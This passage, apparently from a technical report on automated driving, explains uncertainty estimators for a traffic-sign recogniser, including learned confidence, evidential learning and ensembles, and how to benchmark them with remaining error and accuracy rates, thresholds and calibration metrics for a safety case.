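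They add a small branch to the network that outputs a confidence c between 0 and 1. During training, the algorithm mixes the network's prediction p with the correct answer y:

p′ = c × p + (1 − c) × y

The lower the confidence, the more of the correct answer the prediction receives as a "hint". The loss, which training tries to minimise, includes a charge for hints:

loss = −log(p′ for the correct class) − λ × log(c)

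Suppose the network gives the correct sign a probability of 20%, and the penalty weight λ is 0.5. Without a hint (c = 1), the loss is 1.61. Lowering the confidence to c = 0.5 raises the mixed probability to 60% and reduces the loss to 0.86. If the network gives the correct sign a probability of 90%, the same hint raises the loss from 0.11 to 0.40. Training therefore favours low confidence where the network tends to be wrong.

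The resulting number is not a probability of being correct. For a single training image with a fixed prediction, the loss is lowest at

c = λ / ((1 + λ) × (1 − p)), or at 1 if this value is larger,

where p is the probability of the correct sign. For p = 20%, the best c is 0.42 if λ is 0.5, but 0.11 if λ is 0.1. The same bad prediction thus gets a different confidence depending on the price of hints.

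DeVries and Taylor adjust the weight on the confidence penalty during training so that the average of −log(c) approaches a fixed target, 0.3 in their main experiments. This target corresponds to a geometric mean confidence of about 74% on the training images, regardless of how many the network classifies correctly.

The method also needs errors to learn from. When a large network classifies every training image correctly, it starts to give low confidence to easy images. DeVries and Taylor counter this by cropping, flipping and partly masking the images. They also give the network hints only half the time, since it otherwise learns too little about difficult cases.

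*A Systematic Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection Under Representation and Training Paradigm Shifts* (2025) confirms that no hints are available in operation. The car needs one pass through one network, plus the small branch.

### Evidential deep learning

Sensoy and colleagues replace softmax with an output layer that produces an amount of evidence eₖ ≥ 0 for each of the K classes. These amounts define a Dirichlet distribution, a probability distribution over all possible sets of class probabilities. It has the parameters αₖ = eₖ + 1, and their sum is S. Two results follow:

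expected probability of class k = αₖ / S

uncertainty u = K / S

The following invented example uses the 43 classes of the German traffic sign benchmark:

| Image | Evidence | Highest expected probability | u |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear stop sign | 860 for "stop" | 95% | 5% |
| Faded sign that could read 30 or 80 | 430 for each | 48% | 5% |
| Object unlike any sign | None | 2% | 100% |

The faded sign has conflicting evidence, which *Robust Deep Learning for Autonomous Driving* (2022) relates to aleatoric uncertainty. The strange object has no evidence, which the paper relates to epistemic uncertainty. A car that checked only u would accept the faded sign, so the car has to check the expected probability too.

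For each image, training minimises

Σₖ [(yₖ − p̂ₖ)² + p̂ₖ(1 − p̂ₖ)/(S + 1)] + λₜ × KL

where p̂ₖ is the expected probability and yₖ is 1 for the correct class and 0 for the others. The first term penalises wrong probabilities, and the second penalises a widely spread Dirichlet distribution. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the evidence for wrong classes departs from no evidence at all. Its weight λₜ rises to 1 over the first ten rounds of training.

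Evidential networks can use different loss functions. *Calibrated and uncertain?* (2025) describes a version with a loss that Sensoy and colleagues had tried and found to produce excessive belief in classes. A value of u = 5% can therefore mean different things in two evidential networks.

*Conformal Fusion Under Missing Modalities* (2026) cites a finding that models with different epistemic estimates can have identical training losses, so the loss alone cannot show which estimate is right. The method needs only one network and one pass, but Henne and colleagues could not get reasonable results with it on the German traffic signs and excluded it from that comparison.

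### Running costs and the range of values

The following table assumes that one pass takes 5 milliseconds and that the car's computer runs the passes one after another:

| Estimator | Networks | Passes per image | Time per image | Change to training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax | 1 | 1 | 5 ms | None |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 1 | 10 to 100 | 50 to 500 ms | None if the network already uses dropout |
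| Deep ensemble | 5 to 7 | 5 to 7 | 25 to 35 ms | Train every network |
| Learned confidence | 1 | 1 | Just over 5 ms | New branch and loss |
| Evidential | 1 | 1 | About 5 ms | New output layer and loss |

A camera with 25 frames per second leaves 40 milliseconds to process each image. The ensemble just finishes within that time, but even ten dropout passes take too long. A car at 50 km/h travels about 7 metres during 100 dropout passes. Parallel hardware can shorten these times, but it costs more and uses more power.

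The estimators also use different parts of the scale. With 43 classes, the highest value in a softmax output, or in an average of softmax outputs, can't fall below 1/43 (2.3%). In practice, Henne and colleagues saw hardly any values below 20% from dropout and ensembles. Learned confidence and the evidential method covered the whole range but often gave low values to correct outputs. A team that changes its estimator therefore has to determine its acceptance threshold again.

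### What each estimator can detect

The table below relates these methods to model fit, input quality and scope compliance, although none of them was designed around these classes. Entries marked "reasoning" are inferred from how the method works, not from a direct test.

| Estimator | Model fit | Input quality | Scope compliance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax | Responds when two signs get similar scores; misses gaps in the training data (reasoning) | Responds if a defect brings scores closer together; misses defects that favour one wrong sign (reasoning) | Can stay high for wrong answers on unfamiliar inputs (Sensoy and colleagues) |
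| Monte Carlo dropout | Responds to disagreement but understates lack of knowledge (Gillis and Trappenberg) | Responds if a defect makes the passes disagree; misses it if they agree (reasoning) | Understates uncertainty far from the training data (Gillis and Trappenberg) |
| Deep ensemble | Responds to disagreement between networks (Gillis and Trappenberg); misses errors they all share (reasoning) | Deteriorates least as artificial image defects get worse (Gillis and Trappenberg); misses defects that mislead all networks alike (reasoning) | Among the best at detecting unfamiliar images (Gillis and Trappenberg); misses foreign signs that look familiar (reasoning) |
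| Learned confidence | Low where classes overlap in a small artificial dataset (DeVries and Taylor); misses error types absent from training (reasoning) | Responds to defects that caused errors in training; may miss others (reasoning) | Detects unfamiliar images better than softmax in most tests (DeVries and Taylor); misses foreign signs that look familiar (reasoning) |
| Evidential | Shows conflicting evidence in the expected probabilities (*Robust Deep Learning for Autonomous Driving*); u alone misses it (reasoning) | Responds if a defect removes evidence; misses defects that create false evidence (reasoning) | Uncertainty rose for rotated digits (Sensoy and colleagues), but can be too low far from the training data (Gillis and Trappenberg) |

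Most of the unfamiliar images used to test scope are obviously different from the training images, a weakness shared by the tests of the wrapper's similarity measure. DeVries and Taylor trained one network on house numbers and showed it unrelated photographs. With a threshold that accepted 95% of the house numbers, the network accepted 14.2% of the unrelated photographs when it used softmax and 4.3% when it used learned confidence.

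Unlike a wrapper, the five estimators also can't use information that never reaches the network, such as the country, the date or the original image resolution. They don't separate the three classes of uncertainty, since fog and a rare sign can produce the same low confidence. A team can still add the estimator's value to a wrapper as another quality factor and leave the position check to the scope model.

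### Deriving requirements before choosing

Sicking, Akila and colleagues (2022), in *Tailored Uncertainty Estimation for Deep Learning Systems*, propose that teams work out what they need from an estimator before they pick one. The researchers, from Fraunhofer institute IAIS, Volkswagen and the University of Bonn, divide the work into five steps:

1. Describe the purpose of the estimator, its technical limits and the inputs on which it has to work.
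2. Turn the requirements into acceptance criteria.
3. Choose a method that seems able to meet them.
4. Decide how thoroughly to test each criterion.
5. Run the tests, and revise the method or the tests if they fail.

The first step is to check whether the team has access to the network, which can rule out most methods. If a supplier delivers a finished recogniser as a black box, the team can process only its inputs and outputs. It can then use either the softmax score, if the supplier provides it, or a wrapper. Dropout passes, a new branch and a new output layer all require access to the network.

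The estimator usually needs a wider scope than the recogniser. A recogniser for German signs doesn't have to read French ones, but its estimator should report high uncertainty for them. Sicking and colleagues suggest setting limits for describable properties such as lighting, then checking these limits against collected examples inside, outside and on the edge of the scope.

For the second step, they distinguish ten categories of requirements. Three concern the quality of the estimates: calibration across all data, calibration for particular inputs, and usefulness for the decision at hand. Two concern the method's scientific basis and its ability to identify the type of uncertainty. Four are technical: simplicity, suitability for large networks, low computing needs, and little loss of accuracy. The last category covers requirements specific to the application, such as higher uncertainty for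 partly hidden pedestrians.

Each measurable requirement becomes a criterion with three parts: the data it applies to, a quality measure and a threshold. For the sign recogniser, a team might write:

| Requirement | Data | Measure | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| No overconfidence in fog | Stop signs at 50 to 100 metres' visibility | Observed error rate minus stated uncertainty | At most 0.5 percentage points |
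| Fast enough for every frame | All test images | Longest computing time | 40 ms |
| Caution abroad | French stop signs | Share of outputs accepted | At most 5% |

Monte Carlo dropout fails the second criterion under the assumed computing times. All five estimators may fail the third if French stop signs look too much like German ones, and the team would then have to check the car's position instead. Without written criteria, the team might discover this only after training an ensemble.

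The thresholds are the hardest part to justify. To derive a threshold from a tolerable collision rate, the team has to trace the effect of a misclassified sign through every later stage of the driving software. Sicking and colleagues concede that this is "an inevitably qualitative process" with additional assumptions, so a reviewer should ask to see them. They also advise having several experts write criteria independently and checking whether an estimator could meet the criteria without serving their purpose.

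If the team needs to know the type of uncertainty, ensembles are a reasonable first candidate. *VOLTA* (2026) cites a 2022 comparison in which ensembles separated aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty better than dropout and two related methods. The tests on lung scans and street scenes described earlier are a reason to check this for each application.

### What has changed since 2025

The five methods date from 2018 or earlier and are still in use, but opinions of them have changed. *Conformal Fusion Under Missing Modalities* reports that researchers now generally consider Monte Carlo dropout less well calibrated than ensembles and Laplace methods. A Laplace method fits a bell-shaped distribution around the trained weights. Developers can apply it to the last layer of a finished network without retraining if they have access to the weights. However, Gillis and Trappenberg rate this last-layer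 version close to plain softmax for detecting unfamiliar inputs.

More researchers are trying to match an ensemble using only the computation of a single pass. Landgraf (2025), in *Efficient Estimation and Exploitation of Predictive Uncertainties in Deep Learning-based Machine Vision*, trained one network to imitate an ensemble's uncertainty estimates. For a network that labels pixels and estimates their distance, he reports uncertainty estimates at least as good as the ensemble's with about a tenth of the computation.

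Other single-pass methods measure how far an image's internal features lie from those of the training images. Gillis and Trappenberg rate some of these methods as equal to ensembles at detecting unfamiliar images, though the results depend heavily on the network's design and training. Sharing weights among an ensemble's networks to save memory is riskier. They cite a 2026 study which found that the networks in BatchEnsemble, which share most of their weights, behave nearly identically.

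Developers also increasingly start from foundation models, large networks that others have already trained on broad data. *A Critical Synthesis of Uncertainty Quantification and Foundation Models for Semantic Segmentation* (2026) added several estimators to such models. Accuracy fell drastically when one output layer produced both the evidential uncertainty and the segmentation. A separate output layer for uncertainty performed much better.

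Run time can still determine which estimator to use in robots that must react quickly. *ELLIPSE* (2026) uses evidential learning to plan a robot's path because several passes through the network would take too long.

Deep ensembles remain the usual standard of comparison, but their uncertainty ranges can be far too narrow. *Uncertainty Quantification for AI-Driven Crash Simulation Surrogates* (2026) compared an ensemble of ten networks with Monte Carlo dropout for predicting the results of simulated bumper crashes. The ensemble's predictions were more accurate, with an average error of 2.89% compared with 4.50% for dropout. If errors follow a normal distribution, ranges of two standard deviations on either side of the prediction should contain about 95% of the true values, but the ensemble's contained only 42.2%. The dropout ranges contained all of them, so they may have been wider than necessary.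 The task was numerical and used simulated data, so the result is weak evidence about which method is better for traffic signs, but it shows that an ensemble needs a calibration check like any other estimator.

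## Benchmarking estimators with safety-related metrics

A team can choose between estimators by comparing how many wrong outputs the car acts on, and how often it uses its fallback, once it applies a threshold to the confidence values. The team can't compare the values themselves, because a confidence of 90% from a deep ensemble does not mean the same as 90% from learned confidence. Henne and colleagues defined two metrics for this purpose in 2020 and benchmarked the five estimators with them.

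### Four outcomes

Every output is correct or incorrect. It is also certain or uncertain, depending on whether its confidence is above the threshold. Suppose a recogniser processes 1,000 images of signs:

| | Certain (the car acts on it) | Uncertain (the car falls back) |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 900 | 50 |
| Incorrect | 8 | 42 |

The remaining error rate (RER) is the number of certain but incorrect outputs divided by all outputs, here 8/1,000 = 0.8%. The remaining accuracy rate (RAR) is the number of certain and correct outputs divided by all outputs, here 90%. The car switches to its fallback for the other 92 images, or 9.2%. These three shares always add up to 100%.

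Without a threshold, the car would have acted on all 50 errors. The threshold filters out 42 of them, but also 50 correct outputs.

The error rate among accepted outputs is 8/908 = 0.88%. This is slightly higher than the RER, whose denominator also includes the images on which the car fell back. The gap widens as fallbacks become more common. If the RER was still 0.8% but the car fell back on half of all images, 1.6% of accepted outputs would be wrong. Error rates from two papers are therefore comparable only if both use the same denominator.

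Henne and colleagues criticise plain accuracy for ignoring how severe an error is, but the RER also counts every accepted error equally, so reading a speed limit of 80 as 30 counts as much as reading 30 as 80. A team can calculate a separate RER for the dangerous confusions. If two of the eight accepted errors are missed stop signs, their RER is 0.2% of all images.

### Why a low RER is not enough

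An estimator that gives every output a confidence of zero has a perfect RER of 0%, but its RAR is also 0% because the car never uses the recogniser.

Rejecting outputs at random also lowers the RER. If the car rejected half of its outputs this way, the RER would fall from 5% to 2.5%, but the RAR would fall from 95% to 47.5%, and 5% of the accepted outputs would still be wrong. To reach an RER of 0.8%, the car would have to reject 84% of its outputs at random, which would leave an RAR of 15.2%. The estimator in the example reaches the same RER with an RAR of 90%, a gain of 74.8 percentage points over random rejection.

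The RAR also can't exceed the accuracy of the recogniser, 95% in this case, because the estimator only selects which outputs to use and does not correct any. Comparing estimators fairly therefore means fixing one of the two rates, for example by finding which estimator has the highest RAR at an RER of 0.8%.

### Choosing a threshold from the curve

Each threshold gives one pair of values, and plotting the pairs for all thresholds gives a curve. The following table continues the invented example:

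| Threshold | Certain, correct | Certain, incorrect | RAR | RER | Fallback |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 950 | 50 | 95.0% | 5.0% | 0% |
| 0.5 | 940 | 28 | 94.0% | 2.8% | 3.2% |
| 0.8 | 900 | 8 | 90.0% | 0.8% | 9.2% |
| 0.95 | 780 | 3 | 78.0% | 0.3% | 21.7% |
| 0.99 | 500 | 1 | 50.0% | 0.1% | 49.9% |

The number of correct outputs lost per avoided error rises along the curve. Raising the threshold from 0.5 to 0.8 avoids 20 errors but loses 40 correct outputs, or two per avoided error. The loss per avoided error is 24 correct outputs from 0.8 to 0.95 and 140 from 0.95 to 0.99.

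If the safety case sets a maximum RER, the team picks the threshold that meets it with the highest RAR. With a maximum of 1%, that appears to be 0.8, but this RER is based on only eight errors, and its 95% upper confidence limit is about 1.4%. The team can move to 0.95, which has an upper limit of about 0.8%, or test more images. With 80 errors in 10,000 images, the upper limit at the 0.8 threshold would be about 0.96%. In either case, the team should then confirm the RER on new images, because picking the best of many thresholds on one dataset makes the result look better than it is.

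Without a fixed maximum, the team can weigh the harm of an accepted error against the harm of a fallback. If a fallback counts as 1 and an error as 20, a threshold of 0.8 gives a total harm of 8 × 20 + 92 = 252 per 1,000 images, lower than 0.5 (592) or 0.95 (277). If an error counts as 100, 0.95 is the best threshold in the table. If it counts as 1,000, even a threshold of 0.99 gives a total of 1,499, compared with 1,000 for never using the recogniser, so a recogniser with this curve would not be good enough for the task.

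Weiss and Tonella (2022), in *Uncertainty Quantification for Deep Neural Networks*, set the threshold by fixing the share of correct outputs that the system may reject on validation data at 1%, 5% or 10%. They do not use errors to set it, because the errors already seen may not represent those that unknown conditions will cause later.

That is a sound objection to trusting a measured RER too far. However, their rule limits only false alarms, not the errors that get through, so a team that uses it in a safety function still has to measure the RER afterwards. If the RER is too high, the team must accept more false alarms or find a better estimator.

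### The 2020 benchmark

Henne and colleagues used three public image datasets: MNIST (handwritten digits), CIFAR-10 (small photographs of ten kinds of object, such as trucks and dogs), and the German traffic sign benchmark. They trained a simple six-layer network and a deeper one, VGG16. For each estimator, they calculated the RER and RAR at 200 thresholds from 0 to 0.995. They ran the ensemble (seven networks) and Monte Carlo dropout (100 passes per image) at their best settings.

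The ensemble had the best curve overall on all three collections:

| Collection | Effect of raising the threshold | Comparison of estimators |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST | RER falls from 0.3% to below 0.1% with a slight loss of RAR | Dropout reaches an even lower RER but loses almost 4 points of RAR |
| CIFAR-10 | RER falls from almost 12% to 2% with a RAR of 75% | Learned confidence is a strong second; the evidential method is almost as good as dropout |
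| Traffic signs | RER falls at little cost at first | Learned confidence, dropout and softmax are close together |

On CIFAR-10, the system acts on 77 of every 100 images and misclassifies two of them. It falls back on the other 23, of which it had classified 13 correctly and about 10 incorrectly. Rejecting images at random would give a RAR of only about 15% at the same RER, so the uncertainty estimates are clearly informative. However, a fallback on almost every fourth image would be too frequent for most cars.

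Traffic signs were easier. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021), which adopts both metrics, concludes from the same results that some methods kept a RAR above 80% with an RER below 0.1%. It also notes that both metrics assume the system has a safe backup for uncertain outputs.

Henne and colleagues also plotted the shares of correct and incorrect outputs that counted as uncertain at each threshold. For softmax, dropout and the ensemble, the two shares were furthest apart at high thresholds, around 0.8. Learned confidence and the evidential method rejected most errors even at low thresholds, along with some correct outputs. Both had a wide range of usable thresholds, so a small mistake in setting the threshold does little damage.

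### How much the 2020 results prove

In the main comparison, Henne and colleagues ran learned confidence on VGG16 and the other estimators on the simple network, because learned confidence worked considerably better on the deeper network. The two networks had nearly the same plain accuracy, so learned confidence did not gain much from a better classifier. Still, its second place on CIFAR-10 depends on both the method and the network, and these results don't show how well it would do on the simple network.

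The choice of network matters for softmax too. On CIFAR-10, VGG16's softmax values were much more overconfident than the simple network's and much less useful for lowering the RER. The surprisingly good softmax result on traffic signs came from the simple network, so it may not hold for a larger one.

On traffic signs, the softmax curve also ended at a higher RER than the others. This may be partly because the highest threshold tested was 0.995, so a wrong output with a softmax value of 0.997 passed at every threshold. Finer steps near 1 might have extended the curve.

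The evidential method failed on traffic signs with both networks. This suggests that it may take a lot of effort to train, but does not show that it can't work on traffic signs.

Henne and colleagues acknowledge that the MNIST ranking depends on a few wrong predictions. The standard test set has 10,000 images, so an RER of 0.1% means ten errors, with a 95% confidence interval from about 0.05% to 0.18%. They add that differences this small can arise just because each network's training converged to a different solution.

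Testing estimators on the same images allows a more precise comparison, because only the images on which they differ matter. Suppose estimator A accepts ten errors and estimator B accepts five, with three errors in common. Seven errors are then unique to A and two to B. If the estimators were equally good, a split at least this uneven would occur by chance 18% of the time. The evidence that B is better is therefore weak, even though its RER is half that of A.

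This problem is common in machine learning. *Quantifying Uncertainty in Error Consistency* (2025) re-examined published comparisons of image classifiers and found that many reported differences were not statistically reliable. It recommends that benchmarks give a confidence interval for each value and report how stable the ranking is. For an RER comparison, a team can train each estimator several times and count how often the ranking changes.

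### Which class of uncertainty a benchmark measures

Henne and colleagues tested the estimators on separate images from the same datasets they used for training. This mainly measures how well an estimator handles model fit uncertainty. The test images include some poor ones, such as the overexposed right-of-way signs in the traffic sign benchmark, but only in the proportion found in the dataset. The benchmark had no deliberately degraded images or unfamiliar objects, and Henne and colleagues left tests with unfamiliar inputs to future work.

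A team that wants to cover all three classes needs three kinds of test images:

| Class | Test images | What to report |
|---|---|---|
| Model fit | Good-quality images, representative of the scope | RER and RAR |
| Input quality | Images with fog, blur or dirt, each at several strengths | RER and RAR for each defect and strength |
| Scope compliance | Foreign signs, snow-covered signs, billboards | Share of outputs that the car accepts |

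The threshold has to stay the same in all three tests. A car in fog has no labelled foggy images to work out a new one from, so results that use a separate best threshold for each condition would not reflect how a real car performs, unless the car measures visibility and switches between thresholds.

### Results on corrupted images

Weiss and Tonella trained and tested 50-network ensembles, dropout networks and plain softmax networks on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and a collection of European traffic sign images, many of poor quality, from several sources. They set each threshold on clean validation images and then applied it to clean and artificially corrupted test images. In the practice classes, this is a test of input quality, because a corrupted image, such as a blurred stop sign, still shows an object the networks were trained to recognise. Weiss and Tonella, however, call the corrupted images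 "out of distribution".

The table shows their results for a threshold meant to reject 10% of correct outputs. For dropout and ensembles, the confidence is the average softmax value. The RER is the share of accepted outputs multiplied by the error rate among them, and it is approximate because the published values have only two decimals. Each cell gives the result on clean data, then on corrupted data.

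| Collection and estimator | Accepted | Correct among accepted | Approximate RER |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digits, softmax | 88% → 49% | 100% → 96% | below 0.5% → 2.0% |
| Digits, dropout | 88% → 49% | 100% → 96% | below 0.5% → 2.0% |
| Digits, ensemble | 88% → 46% | 100% → 96% | below 0.5% → 1.8% |
| Signs, softmax | 74% → 70% | 96% → 97% | 3.0% → 2.1% |
| Signs, dropout | 69% → 65% | 98% → 98% | 1.4% → 1.3% |
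| Signs, ensemble | 68% → 63% | 99% → 99% | 0.7% → 0.6% |

On the digits, corruption cut the networks' accuracy from about 97% to 75%. All three estimators then rejected about half of the images, which caught most of the additional errors, but the RER was still at least roughly four times as high as on clean images. An RER measured only on clean images would therefore have badly understated the risk, and using an ensemble would hardly have helped.

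The threshold made a much larger difference than the estimator. With a threshold meant to reject only 1% of correct outputs, the softmax network accepted 82% of the corrupted digits and got 15% of those wrong, so its RER was about 12%. With the same threshold, its RER on clean digits was about 3%.

The seemingly reassuring traffic sign results come from a test in which corruption lowered plain accuracy by only one or two percentage points. Many of the original images were already poor, so the additional defects may have made little difference. The ensemble did have the lowest RER on difficult signs, but it triggered the fallback for about a third of them. On CIFAR-10, accuracy did not fall at all. Whether the corruption was too mild or the test did not work as intended, these results can't show how the estimators react to bad images.

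Weiss and Tonella also ran eight ready-made networks on corrupted photographs from 1,000 classes. The corruption lowered accuracy from 74% to 50%. With the 1% threshold, softmax accepted 79% of the corrupted images, of which 61% were classified correctly. Mutual information between dropout passes, the usual estimate of epistemic uncertainty, should in theory respond to unfamiliar inputs, but it barely reacted to the corruption. It accepted 93% of the images, of which only 52% were classified correctly. Its RER was about 45%, compared with 31% for softmax.

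### Images from outside the scope

Calculating RER and RAR requires a correct answer for every image. If a recogniser can output only traffic signs, no output is correct for a billboard, so every accepted output is an error and the RER for such images is the share of outputs accepted. A French stop sign does have a correct answer, but the wrapper cautiously assumes that every output outside the scope is wrong, so the calculation is the same.

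The overall RER depends on how often the car meets such images. If q is the share of images from outside the scope and a is the share of these that the car accepts, then

overall RER = (1 − q) × RER inside the scope + q × a

In DeVries and Taylor's house-number test, the acceptance rates were 14.2% for softmax and 4.3% for learned confidence. If q is 1% and the RER inside the scope is 0.8%, the overall RER would be 0.93% for softmax and 0.84% for learned confidence. The difference is small because unfamiliar images are rare in this calculation. If q were 10%, the overall RER would be 2.1% for softmax and 1.2% for learned confidence, and the choice of estimator would matter much more.

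The formula also shows why a benchmark that mixes familiar and unfamiliar images half and half can't give a usable RER, since the result mostly reflects a mixing ratio that the researchers chose for convenience. It is better to report the two parts separately and let the team that knows where its cars will drive set q.

### Calibration error

Papers on uncertainty more often report a calibration error than an RER. The expected calibration error sorts outputs into groups with similar confidence and averages the gap between confidence and accuracy, weighted by the size of each group:

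expected calibration error = Σ (share of outputs in the group × |accuracy − average confidence|)

The threshold divides the 1,000 outputs from the beginning into 908 certain and 92 uncertain ones. If the certain outputs have an average confidence of 99% and an accuracy of 99.1%, and the uncertain ones have an average confidence of 60% and an accuracy of 54.3%, the error is 0.908 × 0.1% + 0.092 × 5.7%, or about 0.6%.

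Calibration error and the RER–RAR curve measure different qualities. The curve depends only on how an estimator ranks the outputs. If a developer squared every confidence value, a threshold of 0.81 would accept the same outputs that 0.9 accepted before, so the curve would not change, but the values would no longer be calibrated. A constant estimate, like the 0.54% for every image in the invented test set, can be perfectly calibrated but can't rank outputs.

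In the CIFAR-10 results of Henne and colleagues, learned confidence was poorly calibrated because its values were overly cautious, yet it came second in RER and RAR. The ensemble did well on both.

If a team reads the threshold from a measured curve, the uncertainty estimates only need to rank predictions well. They must also be calibrated if the team compares them with a fixed limit, such as 1%, or if another component uses them in a calculation. *How to Certify Machine Learning Based Safety-critical Systems?* (2021), a review of research on certification, recommends RER and RAR but also treats calibration as crucial. Developers can often achieve both good ranking and calibration. Isotonic regression, a correction mentioned in the review, adjusts the confidence values without reversing their order, so it improves calibration and leaves the curve almost unchanged.

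A measured calibration error is an estimate, because nobody knows the true probability that a given photograph shows a stop sign. *ProbabilityBench* (2026) avoids this problem by generating its examples from a specified random process, so each has an exact probability. The examples are text descriptions, so the benchmark cannot be used to check calibration on camera images.

### Other scores for the same four outcomes

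Weiss and Tonella call the part of a system that rejects uncertain outputs a supervisor. They judge it by the accuracy among accepted outputs, the acceptance rate, and the harmonic mean of the two, which they call the S₁ score. *Design, framework and benchmark of safety monitors for black-box classifiers* (Khokhar, Zoppi and colleagues, 2026) presents a monitor called SPROUT and uses different names. Its "residual misclassification probability" is the RER, and its accuracy after rejections is the RAR. It also reports the share of all errors that the monitor rejects ("ε drop") and the share of rejections that were justified.

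All of these follow from the table of four outcomes:

| Metric | Calculation | Value in the example |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy among accepted outputs | 900/908 | 99.1% |
| Acceptance rate | 908/1,000 | 90.8% |
| S₁ score | Harmonic mean of the two | 0.948 |
| Share of errors rejected | 42/50 | 84% |
| Share of rejections that were justified | 42/92 | 46% |

The S₁ score is a risky guide to safety. If the car accepted every output, it would act on 50 errors instead of 8, but its S₁ score would rise to 0.974 (95% accuracy and a 100% acceptance rate). Weiss and Tonella allow for this with a weight, β. With β = 0.5, which gives accuracy more influence, the example scores 0.973 with the threshold and 0.960 without the threshold. A team using this score has to choose the weight first and justify it, which is no easier than setting a maximum RER.

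The share of errors rejected is a good measure of the estimator, but it does not account for how many errors the recogniser makes. A monitor that rejects 84% of errors leaves an RER of 0.8% if the recogniser is wrong on 5% of images and 3.2% if it is wrong on 20%.

Like the uncertainty wrapper, SPROUT treats the classifier as a black box. It calculates up to nine uncertainty measures for each output. Some use only the classifier's probabilities, some compare its output with those of other classifiers, and one tests whether a separate network can reconstruct the input, which is harder for unfamiliar data. A random forest then uses these values to accept or reject the output.

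Khokhar and colleagues trained the forest on the errors of many classifiers on many datasets, then tested it on datasets not used in training, which is more demanding than testing it on new images from a familiar collection. For ordinary classifiers of tabular data, they used 26 datasets for training and 5 for testing, and repeated this with five different splits. They report that SPROUT always rejected a significant portion of the errors and sometimes all of them. Most of the datasets were tables from areas such as network security and hardware monitoring. Only four were image collections, and none contained traffic signs. Khokhar and colleagues also acknowledge that several of the nine measures are poorly suited to images.

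Each of these scores describes a single output. Weiss and Tonella point out that a supervisor is meant to prevent failures of the whole system, but researchers rarely test whether it does. A car that sees the same sign in 20 frames can safely reject a few of them, and a wrong output in one frame may have no effect.

### Metrics for numerical outputs

The four outcomes also apply to a component that estimates the distance to a sign, once the team has decided what counts as wrong, for example an error of more than 2 metres. Researchers usually judge such components by calibration metrics instead, but these can give conflicting results.

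In *Evaluating the Quality of the Quantified Uncertainty for (Re)Calibration*, Wibbeke, Schönfisch and colleagues (2025) compared 13 metrics on 16 real and 10 synthetic datasets, using an ensemble of five networks for each. On one dataset, the ensemble scored as highly reliable on one group of metrics but had the worst score of all on another. They then applied four methods for correcting the uncertainty estimates. For nearly every combination of dataset and method, at least one metric improved and another worsened. A developer could therefore make almost any correction look successful by choosing the metric afterwards.

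To find out which metrics are reliable, Wibbeke and colleagues simulated perfectly calibrated predictions and then degraded them. In one test, they reduced every stated standard deviation by 10%, which makes a model overconfident. Proper scoring rules, which measure accuracy and uncertainty together, generally did not detect the change. The Brier score used in the wrapper studies is also a proper scoring rule.

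Two metrics were the most dependable. The expected normalized calibration error (ENCE) sorts predictions by their stated standard deviation and compares it with the typical error in each group. If the model states 2 metres and the typical error is 3 metres, the deviation for that group is 50%. The coverage width-based criterion (CWC) applies to ranges:

CWC = relative width × (1 + penalty)

The relative width is the average width of the ranges divided by the spread of the true values. The penalty is zero if the ranges contain at least the target share of true values, and otherwise e^(η × shortfall), where η sets its strength. Suppose the ranges average 4 metres wide and the true distances span 100 metres. If the target is 95% and the ranges contain 96% of the true distances, the CWC is 0.04. If they contain only 90% and η is 50, it rises to 0.53.

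All the trained models were ensembles, and the deliberate damage took only four forms, so other metrics might do better in other settings. Small datasets also made the damage harder to detect. The safest course is to name the metric before testing and report the RER at a fixed tolerance alongside it.

### Has the ranking held?

No benchmark published in 2025 or 2026 seems to repeat the comparison of all five estimators by RER and RAR. Later evidence comes from other tasks and metrics, and it only partly supports the 2020 ranking.

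Ensembles have continued to rank near the top. Weiss and Tonella found that no method was best on every collection and at every threshold, but ensembles using the variation ratio, the share of networks that disagree with the overall answer, had the best average rank by S₁ score (2.8 among 15 combinations of network type and confidence measure). Ensembles using the average softmax value, the measure Henne and colleagues used, had an average rank of only 6.3, about the same as a single softmax network (6.2).

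The S₁ score may exaggerate the advantage of the variation ratio. On clean traffic signs with the 10% threshold, the variation ratio accepted 77% of outputs with 97% accuracy, and average softmax accepted 68% with 99% accuracy. The variation ratio had the better S₁ score, although its RER was about three times as high (2.3% compared with 0.7%). For a safety function, average softmax might well be the better choice.

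The ranking of dropout and softmax is less certain than it looked in 2020. Weiss and Tonella report that plain softmax outperformed dropout in their experiments, but the margin was small, with average ranks of 6.2 to 6.7 for a single network and 6.1 to 7.3 for dropout. Since dropout takes many passes per image, it would have to perform better than softmax to justify the extra computation. About 20 dropout passes were enough, and raising the dropout rate to create more variation did not help.

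Simple methods have also done well in later work. netidee's *Final Evaluation and Conclusion* (2025), from a funded project on object detection with small computers, compared four approaches on six datasets with eight metrics, and the simplest performed best. However, the 2026 review by Gillis and Trappenberg still rated ensembles as the most robust to artificial image defects. The findings are compatible because they concern different tasks and measure different qualities.

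Newer benchmarks cover many more methods. *Uncertainty Quantification for Computer-Use Agents* (2026) compares 27 methods for AI systems that operate a computer by clicking on the screen. It repeats each test with 50 random divisions of the data, which addresses the weakness of rankings based on one run. But it scores methods by AUROC, the probability that a wrong output has a higher uncertainty than a correct one. AUROC averages over all thresholds, including those at which a car would reject most of its correct outputs, so the method with the best AUROC can still have a higher RER than other methods at the threshold a car would use. Weiss and Tonella also consider AUROC less suitable than average precision when errors are rare.

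The preferred design can change with the number of fallbacks a system tolerates, which means the curves of two designs can cross on the RER–RAR plot. *Fail-Controlled Classifiers* (Khokhar, Zoppi and colleagues, 2025) compared several designs that can reject outputs. One was a good choice for systems that tolerate many rejections, while another was better where accuracy mattered most.

A team should therefore use the published rankings to draw up a shortlist. It would be sensible to include a single softmax network with temperature scaling, which adds almost no computation, and an ensemble of the same network, which has the best record. If the ensemble's RAR is only one percentage point higher at the required RER, on both clean and foggy images, the team may prefer to use the computing time to process more frames of each sign.

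## Using the classes in a safety case

A car uses an uncertainty estimate to decide whether to act on the current output. An assessor reading the safety case has to decide whether to believe the argument that the car is safe. These decisions are easy to confuse because engineers use the word "uncertainty" when discussing both.

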